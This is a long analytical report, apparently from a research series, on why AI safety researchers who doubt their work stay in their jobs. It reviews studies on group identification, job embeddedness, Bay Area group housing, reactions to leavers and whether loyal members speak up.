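A person whose doubts have softened has no disagreement to hide, and she would not leave sooner if somebody offered to cover her rent. People who identify with the group but do see a problem may or may not speak up about it. In *Örgütsel Özdeşleşme ve İşten Ayrılma Niyeti Arasındaki İlişki*, a Turkish review of research on identification and quitting, Çetinceli (2024) mentions that people who identify too strongly may notice less of what is going wrong, or may notice it and be reluctant to say so.

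Doubts about strategy seem more likely to soften than doubts about the risk, because the students' rosy view was of their group. A researcher at an AI company who doubts the strategy but likes and admires her colleagues could easily conclude that such careful people will stop before they do anything reckless. But the chance that AI causes a catastrophe does not depend on whether safety researchers are pleasant to be around, so the Berkeley researcher could think very highly of her housemates and still think they are wrong about the risk.

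Her opinion of her friends could still influence her indirectly. If she considers them unusually clear thinkers, she may take their disagreement as a sign that she is mistaken. This is sometimes reasonable, since the views of well-informed people are evidence. It becomes a problem if she trusts their judgement because they are her friends, or forgets that they formed their views by talking to one another. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether she had given up her doubts for good reasons. A researcher could show strong and weak identifiers the same new evidence and compare how far each group changed its mind, but would need to know that both had started with similar beliefs and knowledge of the field.

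### When leaving would help the group

In a 2001 paper, *Group Loyalty*, Bozena Zdaniuk and John Levine connected people's identification with a group to staying in it when this put them at a disadvantage. Levine and Moreland later defined loyalty more strictly in *Group reactions to loyalty and disloyalty* (2002), as passing up a better outcome elsewhere "because staying benefits the group". They defined disloyalty as leaving for a better outcome even though this harms the group.

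Under this definition, someone who stays because she enjoys being a member is not loyal, even if she gives up a lot of money to stay. The definition also allows a loyal member to leave when the group would be better off without her. A goalkeeper who cares about her team, for example, might give up her place to a better one. So a person whose real concern is the group's welfare should be more willing to leave than someone who identifies weakly with the group when leaving would help it, and less willing when leaving would harm it.

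By contrast, someone who stays because she has a rosy view of membership has no particular reason to leave when her departure would benefit everyone else. Van Vugt and Hart's results cannot show which explanation is right, because the outside offer in their experiments benefited the member who left.

The distinction matters in AI safety, where a doubter may hold a post or a grant that could go to someone who believes in the work. Suppose a nonprofit can fund five researchers, and one of them no longer thinks their project is useful. If she cares about the group's success and a keen replacement is available, she has a reason to resign. If she stays, she may think she is still the best person for the job, or she may just like being there. To test her loyalty in Levine and Moreland's sense, it would be better to ask what she would do if an equally skilled and more enthusiastic candidate applied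 than to ask whether she would leave for a higher salary.

However, a doubter may not be able to judge well whether she is replaceable. The colleagues who could tell her are often her friends, and they may want her to stay for reasons unrelated to the project.

### Identification and intention to quit

Research on ordinary employees can show whether identification matters in groups that last for years. Most of these studies ask people how strongly they identify with their employer and whether they intend to quit. Çetinceli pooled 32 of them, all from Turkey, in a meta-analysis and found an overall correlation of −0.353, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Employees who identified more strongly with their employer thus tended to report less intention to quit.

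A correlation of this size accounts for about 12% of the variation in people's intention to quit. If both measures follow a bell curve, roughly six in ten employees with above-average identification would have a below-average intention to quit. The tendency is real, but identification would be a poor guide to whether any one person intends to quit.

Other estimates of the correlation are stronger. The evidence review that ScienceForWork summarises gives −0.48. In Çetinceli's analysis, the correlation was −0.411 in private companies but only −0.265 in the public sector. It may be weaker there because public jobs are more secure, so people keep them however they feel about their employer. If so, identification would matter less wherever leaving is hard, and the Berkeley researcher's housing might keep her from leaving even if she felt no loyalty.

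These correlations do not measure loyalty in Hirschman's sense, which concerns why dissatisfied people stay. Happy employees tend to identify with their employer and have no wish to leave. The relevant question is whether identification predicts staying among people who are equally satisfied. ScienceForWork reports a correlation of 0.54 between identification and job satisfaction, and nobody has established which leads to the other.

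A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that satisfaction has a correlation of −0.5 with intention to quit, a figure chosen only for illustration. The partial correlation, which estimates the link between identification and intention to quit among equally satisfied people, is then

(−0.48 + 0.54 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.54²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ −0.29.

On these numbers, the link would be much weaker than the raw figure suggests, but it would not disappear.

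Randsley de Moura, Abrams and colleagues (2009), in *Identification as an organizational anchor*, studied 1,392 people in seven organisations in Britain and Japan, including academic, health, mail and legal ones. Overall, intention to leave was more strongly related to how much people identified with their organisation than to their job satisfaction. Among equally satisfied people, those who identified more were less inclined to leave, and the researchers called identification a "psychological anchor". The result held after they allowed for age, gender, length of service and type of organisation.

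This is some of the best evidence that identification keeps people in a group for reasons besides contentment, and it suggests that a favourable view of the group may not fully explain why they stay. But job satisfaction differs from a good opinion of the group. A nurse can be unhappy with her shifts and still think her hospital is the best in the country, so some of the "anchor" could be the same favourable impression that Van Vugt and Hart found.

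Randsley de Moura and colleagues also found that identification largely explained the link between satisfaction and intention to leave. One reading is that a bad period at work first makes people feel less a part of the organisation, and then they think about leaving. If so, someone in AI safety who has doubts would resign only once she had stopped thinking of the field as "we". The statistics fit this order but cannot prove it, because people may also distance themselves from an employer after deciding to leave.

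Volunteers are a useful comparison because they do not stay for pay. *Predictors of turnover amongst volunteers* (2024) pooled 117 studies of about 55,000 volunteers. Turnover had a correlation of −0.58 with both affective commitment (emotional attachment to the organisation) and satisfaction. So more attached volunteers tend to stay, even though they have no salary to lose. Like volunteers, many AI safety staff chose their work for a cause, although most also need the money. The equal correlations raise the earlier problem again, because volunteers who are attached to an organisation may mostly be those who enjoy being there.

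### Whether questionnaires can separate loyalty from switching costs

Researchers have several names for what ties people to an employer, and these may all refer to the same thing. Oliveira, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *Are "Different" Employee-Organizational Bonds All That Different?*, compared the main ones across more than 1,400 studies. Identification, affective commitment and job embeddedness were so closely correlated, and predicted such similar outcomes, that they looked largely redundant.

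Identification overlaps with job embeddedness, which covers how well people fit their job and community, how many connections they have there, and what they would give up by leaving. Embeddedness therefore includes much of what this report counts as switching costs. If people who score highly on embeddedness nearly always score highly on identification too, a survey that measured only identification could not show that loyalty, rather than embeddedness, kept them from leaving.

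More encouragingly, continuance commitment (staying because one would lose too much by leaving) and normative commitment (staying out of a sense of obligation) both differed from the other measures. A questionnaire that asks people directly whether they feel part of a group, whether they would lose too much by leaving and whether they feel obliged to stay may be able to distinguish their reasons. The Berkeley researcher might feel only average warmth towards the community but feel very strongly that she would lose too much by leaving.

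### Which group a person identifies with

A safety researcher at an AI company may belong to a team, a company, a profession and the EA movement. Identifying with one of these does not necessarily keep her in another. Riketta and Van Dick (2005), in *Foci of attachment in organizations*, found that people are on average more attached to their workgroup than to the whole organisation, and that each attachment is most closely related to outcomes at its own level. Greco, Porck and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Identification at Work*, used 483 studies with nearly 180,000 participants and found a similar match between identification and attitudes at the team and organisational levels, but their results for professional identification were less clear.

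These studies did not cover social movements, but if this pattern extends to them, identifying with EA should predict whether someone remains an effective altruist better than it predicts whether she stays at a particular company. A researcher who comes to think that her employer is making AI more dangerous might leave sooner because she identifies with EA, if other effective altruists agree with her.

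EA identity seems most likely to delay a resignation at a small nonprofit where nearly everyone belongs to the movement. The team, the employer and the community there are largely the same people, so leaving one can feel like leaving them all. They would overlap less at a large AI company, where thousands of employees have no connection to the movement.

### How far the experiments apply to AI safety

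Van Vugt and Hart measured how much students said they wanted to stay, which took no effort to say. Leaving a job in AI safety takes months of applications and awkward conversations. Employees' intention to quit is among the better predictors of whether they leave, but many who intend to leave never do. The experiments show that identification can influence what people want, but not how many resignations it prevents.

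The groups had also existed for only a few minutes. If identification can matter that quickly, it might matter far more after five years, but by then people have also had time to get to know a group's faults, quarrel with its leaders and make friends elsewhere. The students had one piece of bad news and little else to judge by, which left a lot of room for a favourable impression. A researcher who has sat through years of meetings has much more evidence about her organisation.

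Another difference is that the experimenters told the students their group was failing at a task with a clear measure of success, while AI safety has no agreed measure. Someone who comes to doubt the work usually has many colleagues who have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Identification can soften her doubt more easily because there is nearly always a respectable argument for carrying on. For the same reason, many who stay are neither loyal nor deceived, and just find those arguments convincing.

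A person's standing in the group may matter too. *Predicting the Paths of Peripherals* looked at people on the edge of a group. People who identified less strongly with the group were less loyal if they expected it to reject them, but more motivated to work for it if they expected acceptance. A newcomer to AI safety who works hard and never complains may therefore be trying to earn a place, which an observer could easily mistake for deep attachment. The result also suggests that a doubter who fears her colleagues will reject her once they know what she thinks will withdraw if she identifies weakly with the group and remain loyal if she identifies strongly.

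The biggest difference between the investment game and AI safety work may be that money was the only reason to leave in the game. A student who stayed gave up a small personal gain for the group, which is easy to admire. A researcher who doubts her company's strategy may want to leave because she thinks she could do more good elsewhere or would stop doing harm. Effective altruists are supposed to care about these things, so staying for the group's sake would look like a failure by the movement's own standards.

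In social identity theory, identities differ in content as well as strength, and the content includes a group's norms. Effective altruists and rationalists both prize changing one's mind in response to evidence. If members follow that norm, those who identify most strongly should be the quickest to act on a well-founded doubt. But members may instead admire the norm in general and apply it unevenly, for instance by praising people who switch careers into AI safety more warmly than those who switch out. An experiment on students and cash could not show whether members more often follow the norm or apply it unevenly.

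## Friendships, shared housing and overlapping jobs

A researcher who barely identifies with the people around her may still find it hard to leave them, because she shares a lease with them and would rely on them to recommend her for her next job. Identity questionnaires mostly don't measure ties like these. Research on ordinary workplaces shows that such ties modestly help predict who quits. They may matter more in Berkeley, where someone's colleagues, housemates and friends can be the same few people.

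### Job embeddedness

In the late 1990s, most theories explained quitting by how people felt about their job and whether they could find another one. But job attitudes accounted for only about 4% to 5% of the variation in who left. *Why People Stay* (Mitchell, Holtom and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the rest of a person's life can also hold them in a job. It called this job embeddedness and compared it to a web in which a person gets stuck.

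Job embeddedness combines links, fit and sacrifice. Links are connections to people and institutions, such as a spouse or a work committee. Fit is how well the job and the place suit the person, and sacrifice is what the person thinks they would give up by leaving. Mitchell and colleagues measured each one at work and outside it. The table gives a survey item for each combination and an example of how it might apply to the Berkeley researcher.

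| Component | Survey item | The Berkeley researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Links at work | How many coworkers do you interact with regularly? | She sees the same five colleagues every day |
| Links outside work | How many of your close friends live nearby? | Most of them do, and several work on AI safety |
| Fit at work | My job utilizes my skills and talents well | Her training suits alignment research better than ordinary software work |
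| Fit outside work | I think of the community where I live as home | She has never got on so well with a group of people |
| Sacrifice at work | I would sacrifice a lot if I left this job | She would give up the freedom to choose her own research questions |
| Sacrifice outside work | Leaving this community would be very hard | She would lose a cheap room and company at dinner |

Many of the items are questions about facts or numbers. An employee's four committees would count as links even if the employee disliked them all. In this respect embeddedness is closer to switching costs than to loyalty, although people's feelings can also affect the score through the items on fit and sacrifice.

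Mitchell and colleagues surveyed staff at a grocery chain and a hospital in 1998, then waited a year to see who left. People with more ties, or greater "embeddedness", quit less often, with a correlation of −0.24 at the grocery chain and −0.25 at the hospital. Embeddedness still helped predict who quit after the researchers allowed for job satisfaction, commitment to the organisation, job alternatives and job searching, though only marginally among the grocery workers. Fewer than 50 people in the two samples left voluntarily, so the exact figures are uncertain.

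### Ties at work and ties outside it

*Decoding job embeddedness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 250 articles covering about 112,000 people. Actual quitting had a correlation of −0.20 with ties at work but only −0.06 with ties outside work.

In a workforce where half the people have strong ties and half eventually quit, a correlation of −0.20 would mean that 40% of those with strong ties quit, compared with 60% of the others. With a correlation of −0.06, the figures would be 47% and 53%, a gap few managers would notice.

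Studies disagree about whether ties at work matter more than ties outside it. *The effects of job embeddedness* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) found that ties outside work predicted who quit and ties at work did not. *When and how is job embeddedness predictive of turnover?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2012) combined 65 samples and found that both kinds predicted less quitting, even after controlling for satisfaction, emotional commitment and job alternatives. A pooled result deserves more weight than a single study, but the disagreement suggests that the importance of outside ties depends on the setting. Jiang and colleagues found, for instance, that outside ties mattered more in collectivist countries.

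Outside ties usually matter so little probably in part because most people can change jobs without disturbing them. A hospital porter who quits keeps the same spouse, house and church. None of the leavers Mitchell and colleagues reached had moved away. The researchers expected outside ties to matter more in professions such as academia, where a new job often means a new city.

The Berkeley researcher would not have to move either, since the Bay Area has many other technical jobs. But if she knows her friends and housemates through AI safety, leaving the field could put those ties at risk even if she stayed in the same house. Her ties outside work might then affect her decision to quit about as much as ties at work affect other people's. Even so, a correlation of −0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in who quits.

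The effect could be larger or smaller than this in AI safety. Li and colleagues found that embeddedness was more closely related to most outcomes in samples with more young or unmarried people, and many residents of group houses are both. But they also found that embeddedness was less closely related to quitting in more individualist countries, and the United States is among the most individualist.

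A doubter may want to leave the whole field. Li and colleagues also studied occupational embeddedness, meaning everything that keeps people in their line of work, and found a correlation of −0.30 with intention to quit. They did not report a correlation with actual departures. For ties at work, the correlation was −0.38 with intention to quit but only −0.20 with quitting, so the occupational figure probably also overstates the link between embeddedness and staying.

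### Group houses and social life in the Bay Area

A group house is a home that several adults, usually unrelated, rent together. According to *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), the first rationalist group house was Benton House, which was meant to attract talented young rationalists. Mike Blume, a former resident, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community. He told Brennan that thinking about the future of the universe got him out of bed to learn programming. The article is mostly about small groups that went badly wrong, but Brennan presents Benton House as one that went well. Brennan, who is also a rationalist, interviewed several of their own exes and the father of their child's best friend for the article.

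In 2017 the Bay Area rationalist scene had a few hundred people, and four of its group houses were close together on Ward Street in Berkeley. Residents decided to turn the area into a centre for the community, and advertised four more houses with 19 or 20 bedrooms between them. Three of the listings gave rents, which were about $1,030 to $1,100 a month per bedroom. The founder of one existing house, the Bailey, had filled it by inviting people she especially wanted to live with. She said there was always someone interesting around to talk to about gossip, AI or the latest plan to improve the world.

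In February 2023, a visitor to Berkeley talked to about 40 people, most of them involved in AI alignment, about social pressure in the EA community there. For one graduate who had come for an AI safety programme, the first week felt like coming home because everyone else finally took the possible end of the world seriously. In terms of job embeddedness, the graduate fitted both the work and the place very well.

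Someone else who had made several working trips to Berkeley estimated that at nearly every social event they attended, more than a quarter of the guests worked in their office. They had not experienced this while doing similar work in Boston, Oxford or Washington. The Lightcone offices, a workspace for people in these communities and one hub of this social life, closed soon afterwards, in March 2023.

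People outside effective altruism also live with people from work. Ruiz and You (2024), in *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, describe a wider San Francisco scene with about 50 houses listed in a shared spreadsheet. Some were communes with chore schedules, and others housed the founders of AI start-ups and provided meals and cleaning so that the founders could concentrate on work. Very high rents and a supply of large Victorian houses encourage shared living whatever the residents believe.

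People were still setting up EA group houses in cities such as San Francisco and Philadelphia in 2026, but nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety staff live with colleagues. The proportion has probably fallen as the field has grown, because a few streets in Berkeley could not house most of the people who now work in it. Friendships between colleagues are probably much more common than shared homes, at least in the Bay Area.

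### How a shared home could delay leaving

The most obvious cost of leaving a shared home is higher rent. California limits how much some landlords can raise the rent for existing tenants, so a group that keeps its lease can end up paying far less than newcomers. One group of friends moved into a four-bedroom flat in San Francisco in 2022, when a similar flat in the building was listed at $6,500 a month. Four years later, the friends' rent had risen by about 2%, but the landlord had let the similar flat for $9,000. Someone in their position who moved to an equivalent room at the new price would pay about $7,100 more a year.

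This cost comes from leaving the house, though, and resigning from a job does not end a lease. A cheap room could make it easier to resign, because the researcher's savings would last longer while she looked for work. Housemates sometimes help too, as in a house Ruiz and You describe where some members cover the rent of those with less money. Low rent would delay her exit mainly if she expected resigning to mean leaving the house, for example because it was only for people working on AI safety or because she would find it too uncomfortable to stay.

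A doubter who lives with colleagues might well find it uncomfortable to resign. Someone who leaves an ordinary job can avoid former colleagues, but she would see hers at home. She would have to explain her reasons, and her housemates could easily take them as criticism of their own work. The conversation would be harder if she had resigned because she thought a housemate's employer was making AI more dangerous. Such disagreements can end friendships. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, broke with friends at AI companies. A doubter who dreads this might put off resigning until the lease runs out or a housemate moves away, but this would explain a delay of several months better than one of several years.

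People with few friends outside the movement have more to lose by leaving it. One person interviewed in February 2023 wanted to ask honestly whether EA was doing harm, but most of their friends and colleagues belonged to the movement. They feared that if they left for unrelated work, these friends would keep up only superficial contact. They admitted to flinching away from the question and had started trying to make friends outside EA so they could think about it more clearly. They still felt the same way when the interviewer checked some months later.

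This person had not yet begun to doubt. The thought of losing friends had made it hard even to consider the question, so it may have delayed the doubt itself, as identifying with a group can. But they were describing a fear and did not know how their friends would behave. The interviewer also wrote up each conversation as a short story under an invented name, and chose some of the conversations because they were surprising.

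Living with people who work on AI safety can also affect what someone believes. One author credits a housemate who worked at Epoch, a group that researches trends in AI, with drawing them into the field. A housemate's enthusiasm can presumably also help persuade someone with doubts to stay. The Berkeley researcher might come home unconvinced by her own project, hear about a worrying new result over dinner, and then feel that her doubts might be less important.

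It is unclear how often such conversations happen. In 2026, a resident of a house full of rationalists said that EA topics came up relatively rarely there, and thought that housemates from outside would prompt more talk about EA because they would need things explained. So people who see each other every day may not argue about EA much. But if they rarely discuss it, the researcher might also go for years without anyone at home asking why she still does the work.

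Financial insecurity can make all of this worse. Brennan found that people in precarious positions were more likely to be mistreated in the community's troubled groups and less able to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, depending partly on whether they feel secure enough "to push back or leave if they need to". Most AI safety employers are nothing like these groups, but any employee can resign or risk an argument more easily with savings and somewhere else to live.

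### How groups treat people who leave

Evidence on how groups react to leavers comes mostly from the laboratory. *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, an unpublished draft by Van Vugt and Chang (2005), describes three experiments with 60 students each. The students played a version of Van Vugt and Hart's investment game, in which a common fund paid out only if it received enough money. The experimenters then told them that one member had the chance to leave and play a more profitable game alone. They told half the students that this member had left, and the other half that the member had stayed.

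In the first experiment, the students rated members who left an average of 4.0 out of 9 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.8 for those who stayed. They also considered the leavers greedier. They were harshest on leavers who had more money to contribute, and whose departure therefore did more damage. In the third experiment, the students could spend their own money to punish the member. They spent the most on these same leavers, an average of about 50 pence out of a possible £3, although the amounts varied widely between students.

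If people react like this to someone they met that afternoon, close colleagues might react more strongly. Van Vugt and Chang expected harsher reactions to long-serving members, because the rest of the group would have invested more in them. But in the game, members left to make money at the group's expense. Colleagues might suspect the same motive in a doubter who moves from a safety nonprofit to a better-paid software job, but they would have less reason to suspect it in someone who gives up a large salary at an AI company because she thinks its strategy is dangerous. Friends also know far more about a person's motives than the students did, and can forgive a decision they dislike.

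Van Vugt and Chang also describe earlier experiments on how members react to people who leave their group. In one, members of a low-status group still liked people who had moved to a high-status group, as long as the leavers did not disparage the group they had left. In another, criticism of a group's performance upset members more when it came from a former member than from an outsider. A doubter who wants to keep her friends may therefore do better to resign quietly, perhaps saying that she needs a change. Her friends might then not learn that she disagreed with them.

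### When friends make leaving easier

Group houses often change members, which limits how long a shared home can keep anyone from leaving. Some of the houses that Ruiz and You describe let a newcomer stay for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether to keep them. One founder of a network of houses had lost interest by age 27 in living with 30 people. Some rationalist houses broke up at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, often because the residents disagreed about precautions, and others have closed amicably as people's lives changed. Someone who knew many of these houses said that a conflict often ended with one person moving out. So the Berkeley researcher could probably move for an ordinary reason, and nobody would have to see it as a loss of faith.

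Friendships can also survive when friends stop living together. One former member of a close-knit house recalled that two housemates had found them very difficult to live with, but that the friendships grew stronger once they no longer shared a home. This example doesn't show whether friendships survive disagreement about existential risk, and there seems to be no systematic evidence on what happens to friendships when someone leaves AI safety.

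Friends also help people find work. Mitchell and colleagues recognised that someone with many links might hear about jobs they were not looking for. In AI safety, this probably helps people change employers more than it helps them leave the field. A researcher who disagrees with her AI company's strategy may hear from her housemate about a job at a nonprofit. If she no longer believes in the risk from AI, most of her contacts will know only about jobs she doesn't want.

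When one person leaves, others may follow. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) studied branches of a regional bank and more than 1,000 departments of a hospitality company. Employees were more likely to quit if their colleagues had weak ties to the job, even after the researchers accounted for the employees' own ties. Colleagues' job hunting also predicted quitting. Felps and colleagues thought that people compare themselves with those around them, so someone who sees a colleague updating a CV may start to see leaving as realistic.

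In Van Vugt and Chang's second experiment, students could leave their group after learning whether another member had left. In groups of three, 13 out of 15 left if that member had left, compared with 2 out of 15 if that member had stayed. In groups of five, the figures were 11 and 6 out of 15. One departure seems to have mattered more in the smaller groups, where each member was more important to the fund. Students were more likely to leave after someone else did, even though students in these experiments generally rated leavers as less trustworthy.

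These are small samples from an unpublished draft, and the students had very little to lose by leaving the game. But together with the evidence from the bank and the hospitality company, they suggest that close ties could discourage leaving at some times and encourage it at others. While everyone in a house or a small team stays, leaving looks strange. Once a respected member leaves, the same ties may lead several others to leave soon after. If this happens in AI safety, friends should tend to leave around the same time. A researcher would have to check that the friends had not all reacted to the same event, such as a controversial decision by their employer.

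### Attachment or the cost of leaving

Friendship is harder to classify than rent as a reason to stay. If the Berkeley researcher stays because she would miss her housemates' company, she is avoiding a switching cost. If she would feel disloyal for leaving even though she knows they would remain friends, the cause is attachment, but she may not be sure which reason is hers.

The usual measure of embeddedness doesn't separate attachment to an organisation from feeling trapped in it. In the data from Mitchell and colleagues, people's answers about what they would sacrifice by leaving their job had correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 with emotional attachment to the organisation, but only 0.24 and 0.27 with continuance commitment, the feeling that one needs to stay. The items on sacrifice cover pay, freedom and the respect of colleagues, and people tend to like employers who provide these. A high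 score for sacrifice is therefore poor evidence that someone feels trapped.

A better test would remove one obstacle to leaving and keep the group the same, like the imagined offer of a year's salary to anyone who wants to leave the field. Suppose the researcher's housemates learn about her doubts, promise that she can keep her room whatever she does, and go on treating her as before. If she resigns soon afterwards, fear of losing her home or her friends was probably holding her back. If she stays, loyalty becomes a more likely explanation, but she might also be staying for her salary, particularly if a single funder supports most of the jobs she is qualified for.

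Changes in housing could provide similar evidence. If a landlord sells a house, the doubters living there lose their cheap rooms for reasons unrelated to their opinions. But they also lose their housemates' daily company, so a rush of resignations would not show which of the two had kept them in their jobs. A house that stayed together after its rent rose to the market rate would be more informative. The residents would have the same friends but would no longer lose money by moving out, so doubters who had stayed in the field for the cheap rent should become more willing to quit, while those who had stayed out of loyalty should change little.

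Even this comparison has a problem, because any upheaval can make people reconsider their lives. Holtom and Inderrieden cite research across several industries in which a sudden event, such as a spouse's relocation, immediately preceded more than 60% of voluntary departures. A steep rent increase might prompt a doubter to reconsider her career, and she might then resign for reasons unrelated to rent. Researchers would need to compare her with doubters who went through an equally unsettling event that didn't change their housing costs.

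Doubters who have moved away would also be worth studying. Some AI safety staff leave Berkeley for family reasons and keep working remotely. If those with affordable homes and friends outside the field are as slow to resign as equally sceptical colleagues in group houses, housing and friendships probably explain little of the delay.

People may not give reliable answers when asked why they stay. An interviewee in Berkeley in 2023 had noticed that community members explained their decisions with arguments about the issues and played down their social reasons. Concrete questions might work better. A researcher could ask a doubter where she would live if she resigned tomorrow, who would still invite her to dinner, and whether she would resign if her housing and invitations stayed the same.

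## Whether loyal doubters speak up or stay silent

A doubter who stays in her job can still tell her colleagues what she thinks. Hirschman expected attachment to make this more likely, because people who care about a group want to fix its problems. But psychologists who adapted his theory in the 1980s used "loyalty" to mean waiting quietly for things to improve. Later research suggests that attachment can lead to either speaking up or staying silent, depending on what the doubt is about and how the group treats people who raise it.

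### Loyalty as patient waiting

In *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1988), Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues sorted employees' responses to a worsening job into the four types in the title. Exit included merely thinking about quitting, and voice ranged from talking to a supervisor to whistleblowing. Loyalty meant waiting hopefully for conditions to improve. Neglect meant letting conditions get worse, for example by losing interest or turning up late.

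In this model loyalty is a behaviour, whereas for Hirschman it was an attachment that influences behaviour. A nurse who loves her hospital and complains about it every week is loyal in Hirschman's sense, but Rusbult and colleagues would class her response as voice. "Patient waiting" is a clearer name for what they measured, and it is narrower than silent staying, because a doubter can keep quiet without hoping that things will improve.

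The model predicts people's responses from how satisfied they were before the trouble began, how good their alternatives are, and how much they have invested in the job. Investments include friends at work and convenient housing, so they overlap heavily with switching costs. Rusbult and colleagues expected people with large investments to complain more and wait more, since they have a lot to protect. They expected people with good alternatives to complain more and wait less, since they could go elsewhere if complaining led to conflict.

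In their first study, 128 students imagined working for a supervisor who had started giving arbitrary instructions, and rated how they would respond from 1 to 9. Those who imagined having an attractive job offer scored 6.75 for voice, compared with 6.21 for those with a poor offer. They scored lower for patient waiting, at 3.90 compared with 4.86. Students who imagined two years in the job were more inclined to wait than those who imagined two months, but not clearly more inclined to speak up.

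The second study surveyed 473 union members at a communications company. Good alternatives were again associated with more voice, as were larger investments, but these two factors and job satisfaction together explained only about 8% of the variation in voice. Voice was almost uncorrelated with patient waiting (−0.03) and weakly correlated with exit (0.21), so employees who complained were slightly more likely to be thinking of leaving. This result is equally consistent with Hirschman's loyal member, who complains and then threatens to go, and with an unattached employee who has a good offer.

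In the third study, 80 students worked in a simulated newsroom for a supervisor whose feedback grew harsher over three sessions. Their average score for patient waiting fell from 4.35 to 3.62 on a 7-point scale, while their score for voice rose from 3.58 to 4.35. Patience may be an early response that people abandon as things get worse. If so, a new doubter's silence is weak evidence of what she will do in two years. But none of the three studies recorded what people did in a real workplace.

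If the model applies to the Berkeley researcher, her friends and her room count as investments. Her alternatives may be poor because her skills suit alignment research, and poor alternatives should make her more likely to wait. Her investments might make her more likely to speak up, but in these studies investments tended to have that effect mainly among people who had been happy in their jobs. A researcher who loved the work until her doubts began would then be more likely to speak up than one who had always found it dull.

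### Why voice is hard to predict

Michael Withey and William Cooper tested the same four responses in *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1989), following a group of graduates and a group of accountants over time. They expected people to consider a response's drawbacks, whether it would work, and whether the organisation was worth the trouble. These considerations predicted exit fairly well but voice poorly. Withey and Cooper thought voice was harder to predict because it depends on the listener as well as the speaker.

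Withey and Cooper also found that people who believed they controlled what happened to them were more likely to speak up and less likely to wait patiently. They thought the employees who waited seemed more trapped than devoted. If they were right, much of what counts as loyalty in the model may result from the difficulty of changing jobs or from a belief that nothing will help.

In two studies reported in *Employee voice to supervisors*, Saunders, Sheppard and colleagues (1992) found that the way supervisors seemed to handle complaints had a major effect on whether employees would bring one. A doubter's silence may therefore reflect what happened to the last person who complained rather than her own attachment.

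Poor measurement may also have hidden some of the pattern. A questionnaire can count both a polite suggestion and an attempt to win an argument at any cost as voice. Hagedoorn and colleagues (1999) separated "considerate" voice, which takes account of the organisation's concerns, from "aggressive" voice, which does not. Satisfaction with one's supervisor correlated at 0.43 with considerate voice and −0.42 with aggressive voice. A researcher who combined the two into one score could easily conclude that supervisors make no difference.

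### When attached members dissent

In 2008, the psychologist Dominic Packer published the normative conflict model to explain why members attached to a group sometimes defend its norms and sometimes attack them. Norms are shared expectations about what members think and do. Packer distinguished dissent, which means challenging a norm to change it, from disengagement, which means distancing oneself from the group. The table simplifies the model's predictions.

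| | Sees the norm as harmless to the group | Sees the norm as harmful to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies strongly | Conforms willingly | Dissents, perhaps after a long and uneasy silence |
| Identifies weakly | Goes along when it is convenient | Drifts away, usually without objecting |

In this model, a strong identifier's dissent is an act of loyalty, even if colleagues don't see it that way. She also has more to fear from isolation than a weak identifier does, because more of her sense of self depends on the group, so she may hold back until the discomfort becomes too much.

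Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested the model in four studies in *Loyal Deviance*. In the first, they asked people about past disagreements in their groups, and those who identified strongly with their group reported having spoken up for its benefit. People may remember their motives as better than they were, so the later experiments are better evidence. In these, some participants reflected on how a norm could harm their group, and others on how it could harm individuals. Strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals.

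People can thus object to a norm or stay silent about it, depending on which of its effects they have in mind. A safety researcher who thinks long hours are wearing her out might say nothing, but object once she decides that exhausted people are doing bad research. However, it is much easier to dissent in an experiment than to tell five close colleagues that their project is pointless.

People often keep quiet because they think nobody will agree with them. Packer (2009) found that people who identified strongly with a group, and privately worried that something was harming it, expressed their concern publicly whether or not they expected others to agree. If this holds in AI safety, a doubter who identifies strongly with effective altruism or rationalism would not need to find allies before speaking up.

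Identifying with a group may also prevent doubts from forming, as the experiments on failing groups suggested. People who identify strongly could then be slower to conclude that their group is doing harm, but quicker to say so once they have.

### Identification and speaking up at work

Some of the most relevant workplace evidence comes from people who live and work together. In *Voices of Loyal Members*, Jung and Choi (2025) surveyed 455 cadets at a South Korean military academy, where cadets largely run their own community. The cadets reported how strongly they identified with the academy, including whether its successes felt like their own. About two weeks later, a randomly chosen peer rated each cadet on speaking up, and supervising officers rated the cadet's performance.

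Cadets who identified more strongly spoke up more. A cadet one standard deviation higher in identification was predicted to score 0.28 standard deviations higher on speaking up, after allowing for how well cadets got on with their commander and how far they felt the academy supported them. Neither of those two factors clearly predicted speaking up. The simple correlation between identification and speaking up was only 0.19. At that correlation, if scores were bell-shaped, about 56% of cadets with above-average identification would also be above average in speaking up, compared with 50% by chance.

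Cadets who identified strongly with the academy also seemed to benefit more from speaking up. Those who spoke up more tended to get better performance ratings (standardised effect 0.26), while there was no clear relationship among weaker identifiers (−0.06). Jung and Choi suggest that officers trusted criticism more when it came from someone obviously committed to the academy, or that committed cadets expressed it more skilfully.

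The academy officially encouraged cadets to speak up, and the survey asked about suggestions on matters such as procedures and cadet life, not doubts about whether the country needs an air force. Nearly all the cadets identified with the academy to some degree. A cadet one standard deviation below the average still scored about 3.5 out of 5 on identification, so the results are weak evidence about people who have stopped caring.

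Attachment showed no such benefit in *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008), a survey of 499 managers in a restaurant chain. Loyalty, measured as affective commitment to the company, did not predict whether managers suggested improvements to their superiors. Managers who intended to leave spoke up less.

Jung and Choi explain the difference by arguing that emotional commitment depends on being treated well, so it fades when people have reason to complain. Someone who identifies with an organisation, by contrast, can be ashamed of it and still think of it as "we". This is plausible, but Oliveira and colleagues found the two kinds of attachment hard to tell apart. The settings may matter more than the kind of attachment, since a restaurant manager with a complaint can go home to people who know nothing about it.

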